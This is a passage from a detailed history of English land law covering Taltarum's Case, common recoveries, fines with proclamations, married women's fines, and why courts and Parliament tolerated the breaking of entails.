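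Their rule would also have kept many families from using recoveries. The donor's heir would often get the land back if the family died out, so to help A break the entail, he would have had to come to court and give up this reversion. He could refuse or demand payment. If the entail was old, A might not be able to identify him. A buyer who wanted protection from entails he did not know about could not have produced the donor's heir at all, because he would not have known who the donor was.

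In favour of Choke and Littleton's view, a second farm worth £100 a year supports B equally well whoever provides it. Landowners also took warranties from people other than the original donor, such as a neighbour who gave up a claim to the land and promised to defend the owner's title. But accepting any stranger let the parties choose their own warrantor, and they had good reason to choose one without land. Bryan and Nele's rule would not have guaranteed a rich warrantor, but it would have stopped the parties from picking one for his poverty.

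All four positions depend on the premise that a recovery could bar an entail in the right conditions, which the judges took for granted. They had little choice by 1472. Their court handled 70 recoveries that year, and a ruling that recoveries never worked would have threatened the title of everyone who had bought land through one since 1440.

### How an undecided case became famous

No judgment in *Hunt v Smith* is on record. The Year Books, which collect lawyers' notes of arguments in court, contain two reports of the case from the Michaelmas term of 1472, and they do not quite agree. Maitland found the pleadings on the plea roll but not the result.

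A short report from the following year may supply it. Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, an index of the Year Books, summarises an action of formedon from Michaelmas term 1473. The defendant relied on a recovery that someone had won by writ of right against the claimant's ancestor. The ancestor had vouched a warrantor and recovered "in value", meaning that the court had awarded him substitute land. The claimant replied that his ancestor had been holding under a different entail at the time. The defendant argued that this reply was bad in law even if true, but the court gave the claimant the land.

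This is John Smith's argument about the 24 acres, and it succeeded. John is thought to have been bringing a formedon against Hunt while Hunt's suit was going on, and parts of the two cases may have become mixed up in the reports of 1472, which would explain why they are so hard to follow. It is still uncertain whether the formedon was John's. According to the report of 1473, one Chamberleine sued it, and the index has question marks beside the names of Hunt and Smith. Chamberleine may have been the claimant's lawyer, but if he was the claimant, the case was not John's. A formedon was also a suit to get land back, so if John was the claimant, he must have lost possession again after throwing Hunt out, or been suing over a different part of the land.

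Whoever the claimant was, the decision limited a recovery to barring only the entail under which the tenant held the land when he lost the suit. An heir could still claim under any other entail. Later lawyers cited Taltarum's Case for this limit, although the report of 1473 is better authority because it records a judgment. Sixteenth-century lawyers could find that report in the two major digests of case law, Fitzherbert's and Brooke's, where Boston University School of Law traces it to the headings on falsifying recoveries.

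A buyer in the 1470s could pay for a recovery, win it and still lose the land to a nephew with an older deed. Conveyancers eventually dealt with this risk by using the double voucher.

Sir Edward Coke, the judge whose writings dominated English law from the early seventeenth century, gave Taltarum's Case its larger reputation by stating that common recoveries began with it. Most later writers copied him, relying on the confused printed reports without checking the roll, though some noticed that the reports did not really support the claim. In a conveyancing manual of 1839, Solomon Atkinson credited the judges of Edward IV's reign with deciding that a fictitious recompense barred both the issue and the holders of remainders and reversions. But he conceded that this was "not expressly so decided" and that lawyers had inferred it.

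Coke's mistake is understandable. Lawyers learned their law from reports of argument, and the reports of 1472 contained their fullest early discussion of recoveries. The suits of the 1440s produced almost nothing to report because the two sides agreed and had nothing to argue, so those suits survived only as entries among thousands of others on the parchment rolls. A lawyer who looked for the origin of the recovery in the reports would find the first big dispute about one, which came a generation after the device itself.

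Hugh Hunt, the imaginary intruder in later recoveries, shares a surname with the man who sued John Smith in Taltarum's Case. Some have supposed that conveyancers borrowed the name from the case, but Hunt is common enough for this to be a coincidence.

### The common vouchee and the new writ

The judges' disagreement over the warrantor was settled in practice. As recoveries multiplied in the fifteenth century, landowners stopped finding a new warrantor for each suit and began to vouch the same man in case after case. Biancalana traces this development on the rolls. The regular warrantor, or common vouchee, was convenient because he was already at court, he knew what to say, and nobody had to persuade a friend to accept a liability that might prove real.

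The common vouchee was also incompatible with Bryan and Nele's view that the vouchee should be the donor's heir, because no one could be the heir of all the donors whose entails came before the court in a year. Each time the judges let him accept the warranty and default, they acted on Choke and Littleton's view. They also made that view harder to reverse, because a later court that insisted on the donor's heir would have upset every title that depended on the common vouchee.

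In 1440 a judge might have believed that a defaulting warrantor had lost his nerve. Judges could hardly claim to believe this of the common vouchee, because he appeared in court so regularly.

Lawyers changed the writ in 1490, by Biancalana's dating. Until then the claimant in a recovery had normally used the writ of right, as Talcarn did. A landowner who lost a lesser action could often sue again by a higher one, but the writ of right was the highest action for land in the common law, so a final judgment in it ended the matter. It was also cumbersome, because the suit belonged in the first place to the court of the lord from whom the land was held, and the claimant needed that lord to give up his jurisdiction before the royal judges could hear it. Talcarn's writ stated that the lord, John Arundel, had done so.

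Lawyers replaced the writ of right with a writ of entry, which required the claimant to allege a past wrong, which is why Hugh Hunt appears in the later suits. The claimant no longer had to mention the lord's court, but he also gave up the special finality of the writ of right.

The change to the writ of entry suggests that lawyers had come to explain the recovery differently. In the early years they could point to the form of the proceedings, because the claimant had won a final judgment in the highest action and B had no means of undoing a default by a warrantor. With a writ of entry, they could no longer make the first of these arguments and had to rely more on the recompense. Convenience may account for some of the change, since the new writ was simpler to use. But lawyers would have been reckless to abandon the old writ if they thought their clients' titles depended on its finality.

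Biancalana also traces the change of theory through a 1491 lecture by Robert Brudenell, a future chief justice of the Common Pleas. The idea of recompense was older. The defendant of 1473 had taken care to plead that the claimant's ancestor recovered in value, and the dispute between the four judges in 1472 makes most sense as one about whose land could count as a replacement. Around 1490, recompense went from being one feature of a judgment that was hard to attack to being the main reason for saying that the heir was bound. Landowners had by then been suffering recoveries for fifty years.

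## What was a fine, and how did it differ from a recovery?

A fine, or final concord, was an arranged lawsuit of a much older kind than the recovery. The parties to a recovery took their suit to judgment, but in a fine, as Williams explains, they began an action and then compromised it with the court's permission. The name comes from the Latin *finis*, an end, because the settlement was supposed to end every dispute over the land. Parliament was strengthening the fine around 1490, while lawyers were coming to rely on recompense to explain why a recovery bound the heir.

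The first fines settled real disputes. According to Blackstone, a settlement made in the king's court gave such secure possession that people who had no dispute began suits just to get a settlement.

### The steps of the suit

Suppose A wants to convey the £100 farm to a buyer by fine. The specimen fine that Blackstone and Tucker print has six parts: a writ of covenant, a licence to agree, a concord, a note, a foot and proclamations.

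The buyer starts by suing A on the writ of covenant, which alleges that A broke a promise to convey the farm. A has broken no promise and is waiting to convey the farm as soon as the procedure allows. The Crown charges for the writ at a rate that Blackstone gives as a tenth of the land's annual value, so the buyer owes £10.

A claimant who had begun a suit could not simply drop it, because he had given pledges to pursue it. The buyer therefore asks the court for leave to settle. The judges grant this readily, but the Crown charges again, taking three-twentieths of the annual value, or £15. Lawyers called the first payment the primer fine and the second the post-fine or king's silver. Together they come to £25, equal to three months' rent or one per cent of the £2,500 that the buyer might pay for the fee simple. The Crown based both charges on a supposed annual value, so a low valuation would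 have reduced them.

A then makes the concord, an acknowledgment that the farm belongs to the buyer. He can do this in the Common Pleas, before one of its judges, or before commissioners in his own county. Whoever hears him must check that he is an adult, of sound mind and not in prison. A then has nothing more to do, and the clerks can complete the fine even if he dies the next day, provided that the date for returning the writ to court has passed.

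The clerks make a short abstract, called the note, and enrol it. They then write out the whole agreement, naming the parties, the land, the date and the judges. The Crown's copy of this document is called the foot.

### Why a court record was better than a deed

The clerk wrote the agreement three times on one piece of parchment and cut the copies apart along an indented line through the word *cyrographum*. Each party took a copy, and the third went to the royal treasury. According to *Married women and their landholdings* (2013), a study of Berkshire fines between 1310 and 1509, a document of 15 July 1195 contains a statement that it was the first made in this three-part form. The National Archives still keeps the treasury copies, called feet, arranged by county.

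A buyer could lose a private deed, a rival could forge another or deny that the seller had ever sealed it, and the witnesses would eventually die. To forge a fine, someone needed parchment whose cut edge matched the copy in the treasury, and an owner who lost his own copy could have the treasury's found. This is what Blackstone means when he calls the sanction of a court a "perpetual testimony" of the transfer. The courts also treated their own records as conclusive, so the seller could not later deny that he had acknowledged the buyer's right to the land.

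The foot proved that A had acknowledged the buyer's right, but not that A had owned the farm. The true owner could defeat the fine by showing that neither party had any interest in the land. Otherwise, as Blackstone points out, two strangers could have levied (made) a fine of someone else's farm without risking anything of their own.

The form of the acknowledgment determined what the buyer received. In the most common form, A admitted that he had already given the farm to the buyer, and the freehold passed without any ceremony on the land. Landowners used a second form, without that admission, to transfer a reversion, because they could not hand over land that someone else was still entitled to occupy. In a third, A granted a new interest, usually for life or for a number of years. The fourth was a double fine, in which A acknowledged the buyer's right and the buyer granted an interest back.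 It suited family settlements because A could give up the farm and receive it again on new terms in a single document.

### A time limit for everyone else

Unlike a recovery, a fine could protect a buyer from a cousin in an elder branch of the family whose claim did not depend on A, because it set a time limit for other people's claims.

Under the early common law, anyone with a claim to the land had to make it within a year and a day of the fine, a short limit that was justified by the publicity of the proceedings. Parliament abolished this rule in Edward III's reign. For more than a century afterwards a claimant could wait as long as he liked, so when lawyers began to use recoveries in the 1440s, a fine no longer protected a buyer against late claims. Parliament restored the time limit under Richard III and again under Henry VII, but extended it to five years.

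The second of these statutes, from the Parliament of 1489–90, required officials to read each fine aloud in court four times a term for four terms, starting with the term when it was made. All other business stopped during the reading. Under Elizabeth I, Parliament reduced the readings to one a term but ordered the clerks to post lists of fines at Westminster and send them to the sheriffs for display at the county assizes.

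A cousin who was under age, in prison, overseas or insane when the fine was made had five years from the end of that disability to claim. The same was true of a married woman, unless she was a party to the fine. A person whose right had not yet begun had five years from the day it began.

A clerk read the proclamations of a fine aloud at Westminster, where a cousin in Cornwall was unlikely to hear them. Williams mentions a Victorian Act under which every past fine in the Common Pleas counted conclusively as having been proclaimed, whether or not the clerk had read it.

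### How a void fine came to bar the heir

Under De Donis, a fine of entailed land was void. The holder's heirs and the person entitled to the reversion did not have to enter a claim against it, even if they were adults, in England and out of prison. Without a claim, people in that position would otherwise have lost their rights after a year and a day. Parliament had therefore considered the time limit in 1285 and exempted them from it.

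The Act of 1489–90 did not mention that exemption. It provided that a proclaimed fine should "conclude as well privies as strangers", meaning that it would bind both people who claimed through a party and everyone else, but it saved the rights of those who sued or entered the land within five years. If a right descended or fell to someone later "by force of any gift in the tail", one clause gave him five years from when he acquired it.

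The judges held that these words applied to B when his own father had made the fine. Williams says the result was to bar issue who made no claim for five years after the fine. Under the Act's wording, B's five years should have started when A died, since B had no right to the farm before then.

The text gives this interpretation some support, because Parliament listed the people it wished to excuse and did not include the issue in tail. The clause about gifts in tail also shows that the drafters knew a person might claim under an entail and expected him to do so within the time allowed.

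But the clause makes equally good sense if someone other than A made the fine. If a trespasser occupies the farm and makes a fine of it, B's right under the entail is in danger, and the clause gives him five years after his father's death to assert it. On this reading, the time limit protects buyers from old claims that nobody has pursued, while a fine by A himself remains void under De Donis. The judges could have read the statutes this way and kept both in effect.

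Later writers disagreed about what the king had wanted. Blackstone suspected that Henry VII, knowing his nobles' power depended on their property, covertly planned to let them sell their entailed estates. Williams thought the effect on entails "quite apart, as it should seem," from the Act's real intention. The chronology favours Williams. Richard III's Parliament had already restored the time limit, so the idea was not Henry's, and the wish to make titles safer is enough to explain both Acts. Henry also had little need of a hidden clause in a statute on fines to loosen entails, since his nobles could already use recoveries, which removed C's claim as well as B's.

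The doubts lasted until Parliament ended them by an Act in 1540. If an adult made a proclaimed fine of land entailed to him or his ancestors, it immediately barred him and all heirs who claimed under that entail, so B no longer had five years in which to claim. The Act excepted some land that widows held from their husbands' families and some in which the Crown had the reversion. After 1540 a fine barred the heir under an Act of Parliament, while the stated reason for barring him by a recovery was still that he would get other land from the court crier.

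### What the buyer of the farm received

The Act of 1540 barred only heirs who claimed under the entail, so it did not bar C, who was not A's heir and whose remainder came from the original grantor. A fine also had no warrantor who was supposed to provide a substitute farm, so lawyers could not argue, as they did in a recovery, that C had been compensated.

If A conveys the farm by fine, the buyer is therefore safe from B and all of A's other descendants. But when the last of them dies, C or his heir can take the farm. Lawyers called the buyer's interest a base fee. He can sell it or leave it to his children, and it may last for centuries.

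This uncertainty reduced the price. A buyer who pays £2,500 for a farm that yields £100 a year accepts a return of four per cent. At that rate, a base fee certain to last a hundred years would be worth about £2,450, and one certain to last forty years about £1,980. If A had no children and died after fifteen years, the buyer would have had only £1,110 worth of rent, no more than he would have got from an ordinary deed for A's lifetime. Nobody could know in advance how long the base fee would last, so the buyer had to judge how long another family was likely to survive.

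When the line ended, C had to act within five years. If he did not know that A's last descendant had died, or could not prove it in time, the buyer's family might keep the farm for good.

A fine was enough in one common situation, where the grantor had named nobody to take the land after the entail and A had since inherited the reversion. A's fine then barred his issue and transferred the reversion as well, so the buyer got the fee simple.

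A fine was also useful to an heir who could not arrange a recovery. John Barker, for example, could not have suffered an effective recovery if Abraham and Cecilia, who held the land for their lives, had refused to join in. He could still have made a fine without them, because the Act of 1540 covered entails that had not yet come into possession. The fine would have barred his own descendants and allowed him to sell or mortgage a base fee. A lender would have offered poor terms, since he would have had to wait for Abraham and Cecilia to die before he got the land, and might then have lost it if John's line failed.

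### The two devices compared

| | Fine with proclamations | Recovery with double voucher |
|---|---|---|
| A's descendants, including B | Barred | Barred |
| C, who has the remainder | Not barred until five years after A's line ends | Barred |
| A cousin with a separate, older claim | Barred after five years | Not barred |
| What the buyer gets from A | A base fee | A fee simple |
| People who must take part | A and the buyer | The demandant, the tenant to the praecipe, A and the common vouchee, with the consent of anyone else who holds the present freehold |
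| Time needed | Proclamations over four terms | Judgment within a term, if the court is sitting |

Buyers who wanted to be rid of the entail usually preferred a recovery because of the difference shown in the second row. A fine gave better protection against the cousin, but a careful buyer could have both. Conveyancers often had the landowner first make a fine, which transferred the freehold to the tenant to the praecipe, and then suffer the recovery.

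The costs are harder to compare. The parties to a fine paid the Crown a known share of the land's value, and had to pay lawyers and clerks as well. Williams gives no figure for a recovery, but says that the papers passed through so many hands that mistakes were frequent and the expense was always great. A fine probably cost less in professional fees, because it involved fewer people and no chain of warranties.

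The fine was also safer for a seller in poor health. He could make his acknowledgment to commissioners near his home, whereas he might die before the court could hear a recovery.

### Fines of a married woman's land

Fines had another use that did not depend on entails. A husband controlled his wife's land and received its income during the marriage, but he could not sell her inheritance without her. She could not convey it by an ordinary deed either, because the law presumed that a wife acted under her husband's influence. The couple could sell it together by fine. Blackstone calls this "almost the only act" that the law permitted a married woman to do.

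The law allowed a fine to bind a wife because the judge or commissioner who took the acknowledgment first examined her in private. He asked whether she was acting freely or because her husband had compelled her. If she said she was willing, the fine bound her and her heirs.

Wives often took part in fines. For the 1,321 fines in the Berkshire files for 1310 to 1509, *Married women and their landholdings* counts 407 appearances by married women as plaintiffs and 910 as defendants. Single women and widows together account for fewer than a hundred. Wives were defendants more than twice as often as they were plaintiffs, and the defendant was normally the person giving up the land.

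The study treats the fines as evidence that wives effectively managed the sale and inheritance of their estates, and some of its examples support this. In the fifteenth century Elizabeth Fynderne acquired land through several fines that directed it to her own heirs. One of them covered six houses, 200 acres of arable and 100 acres of wood around Aldermaston and Reading. Because those terms were on record in the royal treasury, her husband's relations would have found it hard to claim the land as his.

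The 910 appearances as defendants are weaker evidence of what wives wanted. A buyer needed the wife's name whether the sale was her idea or her husband's, since without it she or her heirs might reclaim the land after his death. The buyer might also worry about dower, a widow's right to hold part of her husband's land, commonly a third, for her life. According to the study, fines did not affect dower. But Blackstone, describing the law of the 1760s, lists a fine among the ways a wife could lose it, so buyers of his time had a reason to include her even when the land was her husband's.

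A husband could not complete the sale without his wife, and the private examination let her stop it by telling an official, out of her husband's hearing, that she did not consent. An honest examiner could prevent the sale if she had been brought to court under threat and was prepared to say so.

The examiner asked the wife whether she consented, but had no duty to find out whether the price was fair or what she would receive from it. Saying no was dangerous, because she would go home with the same husband afterwards. A wife's money normally became her husband's, so she could answer truthfully, lose her inheritance and have no share of the price of her own.

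The wife's answer in the examination also protected the buyer, because once the fine recorded her consent, she could not undo the sale by proving that her husband had threatened her beforehand. If the examination was careless, she was therefore worse off than if nobody had examined her, since the sale would not then have bound her.

The feet of fines, the copies kept in the treasury, cannot show how many wives refused consent. If a wife told the judge that her husband was forcing her and the judge stopped the proceedings, the clerks wrote out no agreement and the treasury received no copy.

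## Why did courts, Crown and Parliament allow it?

No judge of the 1440s is known to have explained why he let a landowner lose a case on purpose. The explanations come from later writers, most of whom believed that recoveries began with Taltarum's Case and therefore looked for motives in 1472. Several of these explanations do not fit a practice that began around 1440, though some help explain why it lasted nearly four hundred years.

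### Judges and perpetual entails

Coke and Blackstone credited the judges with the change. In Coke's account, the judges of Edward IV's reign saw the harm De Donis had done by tying up land, consulted one another and resolved that a recovery would bar an entail. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article *RECOVERY*, which follows Blackstone, attributes the change to "the finesse of the courts of law" and says the purpose was to end "all fettered inheritances".

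Earlier judges had done much to protect entails. The old law of warranty presumed that no man would disinherit his heir without leaving him something in return. As Sullivan explains in *Lecture XVII*, the judges stopped applying this presumption to tenants in tail after De Donis, since any of them could have used it to defeat the statute. Less than twenty years before the first recovery, later judges made the restraint on sale perpetual, so they probably did not object to perpetual entails in principle.

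The surviving reports of Taltarum's Case do not show that the court wanted reform either. Two of the four judges favoured a rule that would have made recoveries much harder to arrange, and the next year the court gave an heir his land back despite a recovery. The reporters were interested in points of pleading and may have left out anything the judges said about policy, so the lack of such remarks is weak evidence that the judges had no policy in mind.

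Littleton, one of the four, did not mention recoveries in his textbook. A lecture outline from the Ames Foundation calls the omission "particularly remarkable", given the court he sat on in 1472. He also left out uses, although he had employed one himself in place of a will, so the omission does not show that he disapproved of recoveries. But if his court had just deliberately reformed the law of entails, he would have had good reason to mention it.

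Judges' hostility to perpetual entails is much better documented for the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when they rejected clauses that landowners had drafted to prevent recoveries. Coke was one of those judges, and he probably attributed his own generation's views to the court of 1472. This hostility therefore helps to explain why later courts defended the recovery, but there is little sign of it when the first recoveries came before the judges.

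### The Crown and the land of traitors

Blackstone also told a political story, in which Edward IV noticed during the wars between York and Lancaster how little a conviction for treason hurt a family whose land was entailed. The Crown could keep a traitor's entailed land only for his lifetime, so once he was executed it passed to his heir. The nobles valued this protection too much to let Parliament repeal De Donis. According to Blackstone, Edward therefore allowed Taltarum's Case to come before the judges so that they could provide another way to break entails.

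The first recovery on the rolls dates from 1440, two years before Edward IV was born. Most of the growth before Taltarum's Case happened in his reign, so he could have encouraged an existing practice, but Blackstone cites no document showing that he did.

Recoveries were also a poor way to make land forfeitable for treason. A recovery freed land only if the holder chose to suffer one, and a lord planning a rebellion had good reason to keep his entail. If a holder used a recovery to make a new family settlement, the land often went straight into another entail, which protected it from the Crown just as well. The king gained only if someone ended up with the land in fee simple and then committed treason.

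Henry VIII's government openly made a traitor's entailed land forfeit, along with the traitor's other land, in the treason legislation of 1534. This would have been unnecessary if recoveries had already exposed entailed land to forfeiture. Later in the reign, Parliament stopped recoveries from destroying entails that the king had granted and in which he kept the reversion. The Crown restricted recoveries when they threatened its own property but left other people's entails unprotected.

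### Lawyers, officials and fees

Lawyers devised the recovery, and they had an interest in its success because they also bought land. They knew that if they bought an entailed manor without a recovery, the seller's son could later claim it back.

The Crown's officials also had a financial interest in recoveries. Around 1490, claimants began to use new writs of entry, and Chancery charged for these according to the value of the land. The charges cannot explain why the judges had accepted recoveries fifty years earlier, but they gave later governments a reason not to abolish the procedure.

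By the eighteenth century, would-be reformers expected officials to resist. *RECOVERY* suggests letting a tenant in tail bar his entail by a deed enrolled in court, without a lawsuit. It adds that if the "emoluments of the officers" deserved attention, a fee on each enrolment could make up for the lost income. There would have been no need to offer this if the officers didn't mind losing the business.

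It is less clear that lawyers as a whole needed recoveries for their income. If recoveries had never worked, lawyers would still have made money from entails, because heirs would have brought more actions of formedon and buyers would have paid lawyers to search for old entails and argue about warranties. Lawyers gained more distinctive benefits from recoveries as buyers of land and as advisers who could promise clients a safe title.

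### What landowners used recoveries for

Biancalana traced 334 of the transactions behind recoveries. About 90 per cent were sales or resettlements, with around 150 of each. In a resettlement, the landowner changed the terms on which his family held the land. The familiar picture of a spendthrift selling the family estate can therefore fit only about half of these cases. The sample depends on surviving documents, so it favours people who kept good archives.

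Marriage was a common reason to change existing land settlements. Biancalana shows that in 1200 the bride's relations usually gave land to her husband, but by 1320 her father normally paid money, and the groom or his father settled land on the couple in tail. A groom's family could not easily do this with land that an older deed already reserved for someone else.

For example, A might hold a manor under his grandfather's entail, which allows only male descendants to inherit. A's son B is to marry, and the bride's father offers £200 if the manor goes to the couple and their children, daughters included. Under the old entail, if B has only daughters, the manor will go to A's brother D. A recovery removes D's claim and lets A make the settlement the bride's father wants. The marriage then brings in £200, and the manor stays in the family.

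Landowners' interest in recoveries does not explain why they also wanted entails. They were strongly represented in Parliament and could have tried to repeal De Donis, which would have let them sell without a lawsuit. Yet they kept making new entails, often at the end of the same transaction that broke an old one.

Landowners gained more from keeping the statute and evading it when necessary than they would have from repeal. As long as A's entail stood, his creditors could not take the land after his death, and until 1534 his family would not permanently lose it if he was convicted of treason. If A needed money or wanted different terms for his son's marriage, he could suffer a recovery. After repeal, he could still have sold the manor, but he would have lost the protection against creditors and the Crown. The combination was worse for B, because A could still use a recovery to end B's inheritance,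 even though A's creditors could not take it.

B's view of recoveries was also likely to change. At twenty he might worry that his father would sell. If A died with the entail intact, B became the tenant in tail and had the same power over his own son. A ban would have most benefited children, descendants not yet born and distant relations whose claims might never mature. Few of them had any influence in Parliament.

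### The people who lost

A recovery left the disinherited heir few grounds for a challenge in court. He could look for a technical fault, such as a defendant who did not hold the freehold, or for a second entail that the recovery did not cover. If he found neither, he could still petition the Chancellor or the king for help that the common law courts would not give.

Very few petitions complaining of recoveries survive. Biancalana discusses one, the Wakehurst petition, which presents the case of those who lost by the procedure. Such petitions were hard to argue because a well-managed recovery followed the rules at every step, so the petitioner could not accuse the judges of breaking them. He had to persuade the Chancellor that the landowner should not have used a lawful procedure, either because the landowner owed the land to his heir or because the original donor had wanted it to stay in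 the family.

There were few petitions, which suggests that recoveries caused no widespread outrage, but more people felt wronged than petitioned. An heir might learn of the recovery only when his father died, and the holder of a remainder might never learn of it. Some heirs were infants. Others had better options than a petition. In the dispute of 1472, John Smith simply entered the land at Portreath, and the claimant in the dispute of 1473 sued for his land and won. An heir who took legal advice might also hear that a petition was not worth the cost.

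Biancalana finds it hard to tell what people thought of recoveries in general, but he sees no evidence of widespread disapproval. He concludes that the norms about disinheriting heirs conflicted too much to support a general rule. Most landowners would have agreed that a man should not strip his heir of the family land without good reason, but also that he should pay his debts, honour a sale for which he had taken the money, and provide for his daughters and younger sons. A man with one manor could not always do all of these things.

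It was not even clear who counted as the heir. In the marriage example, D can say that A has disinherited him, since the grandfather's deed named male descendants and D was next in line after B and his sons. But if B has daughters, they would be his heirs under the ordinary law of inheritance, and the grandfather's entail had shut them out. A rule against disinheriting heirs would not settle whether to protect D or the daughters. A ban on recoveries would have decided every such case in favour of whoever the oldest deed happened to name.

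This explains the public's tolerance better than the idea that everyone approved. A neighbour might think that one father had cheated his son and another had sensibly provided for his daughters, though both had used the same lawsuit. To stop only the first, the judges would have had to investigate each family's circumstances. The parties brought them a claim about Hugh Hunt or a broken warranty, and nobody in the courtroom had a reason to ask about the family.

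### Why nobody stopped it early

Parliament had already seen landowners lose cases on purpose. Churchmen used such cases to get round the statutes of mortmain, which restricted gifts of land to religious houses. A donor who wanted to give a manor to a monastery let the monks sue him on an invented title and did not defend the case, so they received the land by judgment instead of by gift. *RECOVERY* credits churchmen with inventing common recoveries, but this is true only of the basic idea. They did not need the warranty and the promise of substitute land that landowners later used against their heirs.

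Parliament stopped religious houses from gaining land through collusive lawsuits in 1285, in the same statute that contains De Donis. A later chapter required a jury to find out whether a religious house that won land by default had a right to it. If it had none, the lord from whom the land was held could claim it. The same safeguard would have destroyed the common recovery, because a jury would have found that the claimant had no title and had arranged the case with the landowner.

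No Parliament extended the safeguard to entails in general. Lords had lost money when land went to a monastery, because a monastery never died, married or left a child as heir, the events that brought a lord his payments. When A broke an entail and sold to another layman, the lord still had a mortal tenant. B and C lost out, but they were less able than the lords to get a statute passed.

The judges of the 1440s had no dispute to decide, because the two sides agreed on the result and no lawyer objected on behalf of the heir. Every step also had a respectable precedent. A judge could have refused on his own initiative to give judgment, but he would have had to accuse the parties of collusion when their papers looked like those of an honest case. Since there were only a handful of such suits each year, he may not have noticed a pattern.

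Any challenge to a recovery came late, because B had no right to the land until A died and could not bring a formedon before then. If A suffered a recovery in 1442 and lived another twenty years, B could first test it in 1462. By that time landowners had suffered well over a hundred recoveries, and buyers had relied on them in paying for land. The courts therefore had little chance to reject the device while doing so would still have disrupted few titles.

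After that, the common recovery survived because a successful attack on it would have thrown so many landowners' titles into doubt. By 1502 there were 240 recoveries a year, and land from the earlier ones had passed to heirs and further buyers. Coke describes how Sir James Dyer, chief justice of the Common Pleas under Elizabeth I, rebuked a barrister who had attacked common recoveries in argument, telling him that a man who dared to speak against them was not worthy of the profession.

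The danger to existing titles is a strong explanation for why the courts allowed recoveries, because a judgment that they did not bar entails would have applied to past recoveries as well as new ones. It does not explain Parliament's inaction, since a statute could have confirmed every past recovery and forbidden new ones from a fixed date. Parliament most likely never did this because landowners wanted to keep the power to break entails for themselves.

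### Conscience and the charge of fraud

Some lawyers still doubted whether a man could honestly keep land he had obtained through a recovery. Christopher St German, a lawyer of Henry VIII's time, took up the question in *Doctor and Student*, a dialogue between a doctor of divinity and a student of English law. Johnson, in a thesis on St German, dates the Latin version to 1528 and the English one to about 1530. Law students read the book for more than two centuries. Its speakers ask what a person may do in good conscience as well as what a court will allow, so the judges' acceptance of recoveries did not settle the matter for them.

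The attack on recoveries begins with De Donis, a valid statute that ordered people to respect the giver's wishes. On this view, a landowner who defeats the statute by agreement with his buyer wrongs his heir, and a buyer who knows about the entail helps him do it. The judgment excuses neither man, since they arranged it. A court could treat the order that the crier provide substitute land as compensation, but the two men could not in good conscience do so, because they knew when they chose him that he had no land.

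Some people argued that escaping the statute was no sin because its makers had passed it out of pride, to exalt their own families. This argument is weak because many binding laws have had selfish supporters, and if a bad motive released people from a statute, every landowner could decide for himself which statutes to obey. Long acceptance of the procedure is a better defence. A buyer who paid a fair price, followed his lawyer's advice and used the same procedure as his neighbours had not behaved like a thief, even if the procedure itself was hard to justify.

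St German proposed that Parliament either make entails so strong that no recovery, fine or warranty could break them, or turn them all into fee simple, so that an owner could sell by an ordinary deed without paying for a lawsuit or troubling his conscience. Either change would have made the written law match the practice. Parliament did neither, though in 1540 it confirmed that a fine could bar the heir.

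By Blackstone's time, the concern was largely about good taste rather than conscience. He approved of breaking entails, but the method embarrassed him. The sentence in *RECOVERY* reads "While we applaud the end, we cannot but admire the means", where "admire" probably has its older meaning of "wonder at".

Jeremy Bentham, who had heard Blackstone lecture at Oxford and became a fierce critic of his, defined a legal fiction as a "wilful falsehood" by which people stole legislative power they did not dare to claim openly. He also accused judges and lawyers, whom he called "Judge and Company", of keeping up complicated and untruthful procedures because they earned fees from them.

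Bentham's charge that judges stole power fits the recovery well. Parliament had denied the tenant in tail the power to sell, and the courts gave it to him without announcing that they had changed the law. The complaint about fees is also partly justified, although fees do not explain how the practice began. But the charge of stolen power oversimplifies the early recoveries, because landowners and their lawyers brought the suits and the new rule arose when judges did not refuse them.

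Henry Maine defended legal fictions in *Ancient Law* (1861), a history of how legal systems change. He defined a legal fiction as any assumption that hides, or pretends to hide, the fact that a rule now works differently although its wording has not changed. He thought it ignorant to condemn fictions as merely fraudulent. People in an early society may need the law to change but refuse to let anyone alter it openly, and a fiction changes it without offending their respect for the old rule. He did not recommend fictions to his own contemporaries, who had a legislature that could change the law directly.

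Fraud ordinarily requires a victim who believes something false, and the judges who heard the later recoveries knew what the parties were doing. B and C suffered the loss, but usually because nobody told them about the case, and the false statements on the roll were not addressed to them. It is therefore more accurate to say that the parties and the court evaded a statute together than that the parties tricked the court. The result was no fairer to B, who might have got a remedy more easily if the parties had deceived the judges.

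Maine's defence also depends on open change being impossible. This may have been true in the 1440s, if Blackstone was right that the nobles would never have agreed to repeal De Donis. It was no longer true by 1540, when Parliament openly allowed an adult tenant in tail to bar his heirs by a fine. Parliament could have given him a similar power to bar remainders by a deed. Instead, landowners went on barring remainders through collusive lawsuits, based on a fictitious trespass by Hugh Hunt, for almost three hundred years.

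## Could a landowner draft an entail that no recovery would break?

A landowner who entailed his manor on his son knew that the son, or a later heir, could undo the entail with the help of a court crier. Some landowners therefore asked their lawyers for wording that would prevent a recovery or make it ruinous, but judges rejected most of these attempts. The arrangement that lasted, the strict settlement, divided ownership of the land between father and son. Recoveries were still allowed, but neither man could suffer a full one alone while both were alive.

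### Conditions against selling

The simplest precaution was to grant a manor to A and the heirs of his body on condition that, if any holder sold it, the grantor or his heirs could enter and take it back.

Littleton, one of the four judges in Taltarum's Case, wrote in his textbook that a condition banning all sales was void if attached to a fee simple, because the power to sell was part of what the grantor had given. He thought the same condition was valid if attached to an entail, because De Donis already forbade the holder to sell and so the condition took no right from him. Judges in cases of the 1490s also treated such conditions on entails as valid.

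A valid condition still did little for the family, because only the grantor and his heirs could enforce it. If A sold and the grantor's heir entered, the heir took the land as the grantor had held it before the gift, and the entail ended. B lost his inheritance and C lost his remainder because of A's sale.

The grantor's heir did not have to enforce the condition by entering the land, and a buyer could pay him to give up the right to do so. If a father had made the gift to his eldest son, the condition might become useless when the father died, because the son would then be the grantor's heir and would have to enforce it against himself.

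Littleton describes how Rickhill, a judge of Richard II's reign, tried to stop his sons from selling entailed land. Rickhill entailed the land on his eldest son and provided that if the son sold it, his interest would end and the land would go to the second son, and so on through the family. Littleton thought the gifts to the younger sons were void. The right to enter after a breach belonged to the grantor or his heirs, and the second son had no right to the land until his brother sold it, by which time the buyer had it.

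### Clauses that took effect on an attempt to sell

The Statute of Uses of 1536 gave drafters an answer to Littleton. When the statute turned a person's use into legal ownership, he held the land on the same terms as he had held the use ("after such quality, manner, form and condition", in the text given in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*). A landowner could therefore convey a manor to friends, to the use of A and his descendants until A tried to sell it, and then to the use of A's brother D. If A tried to sell, the use would shift to D, and the statute would make D the legal owner without involving the grantor's heir.

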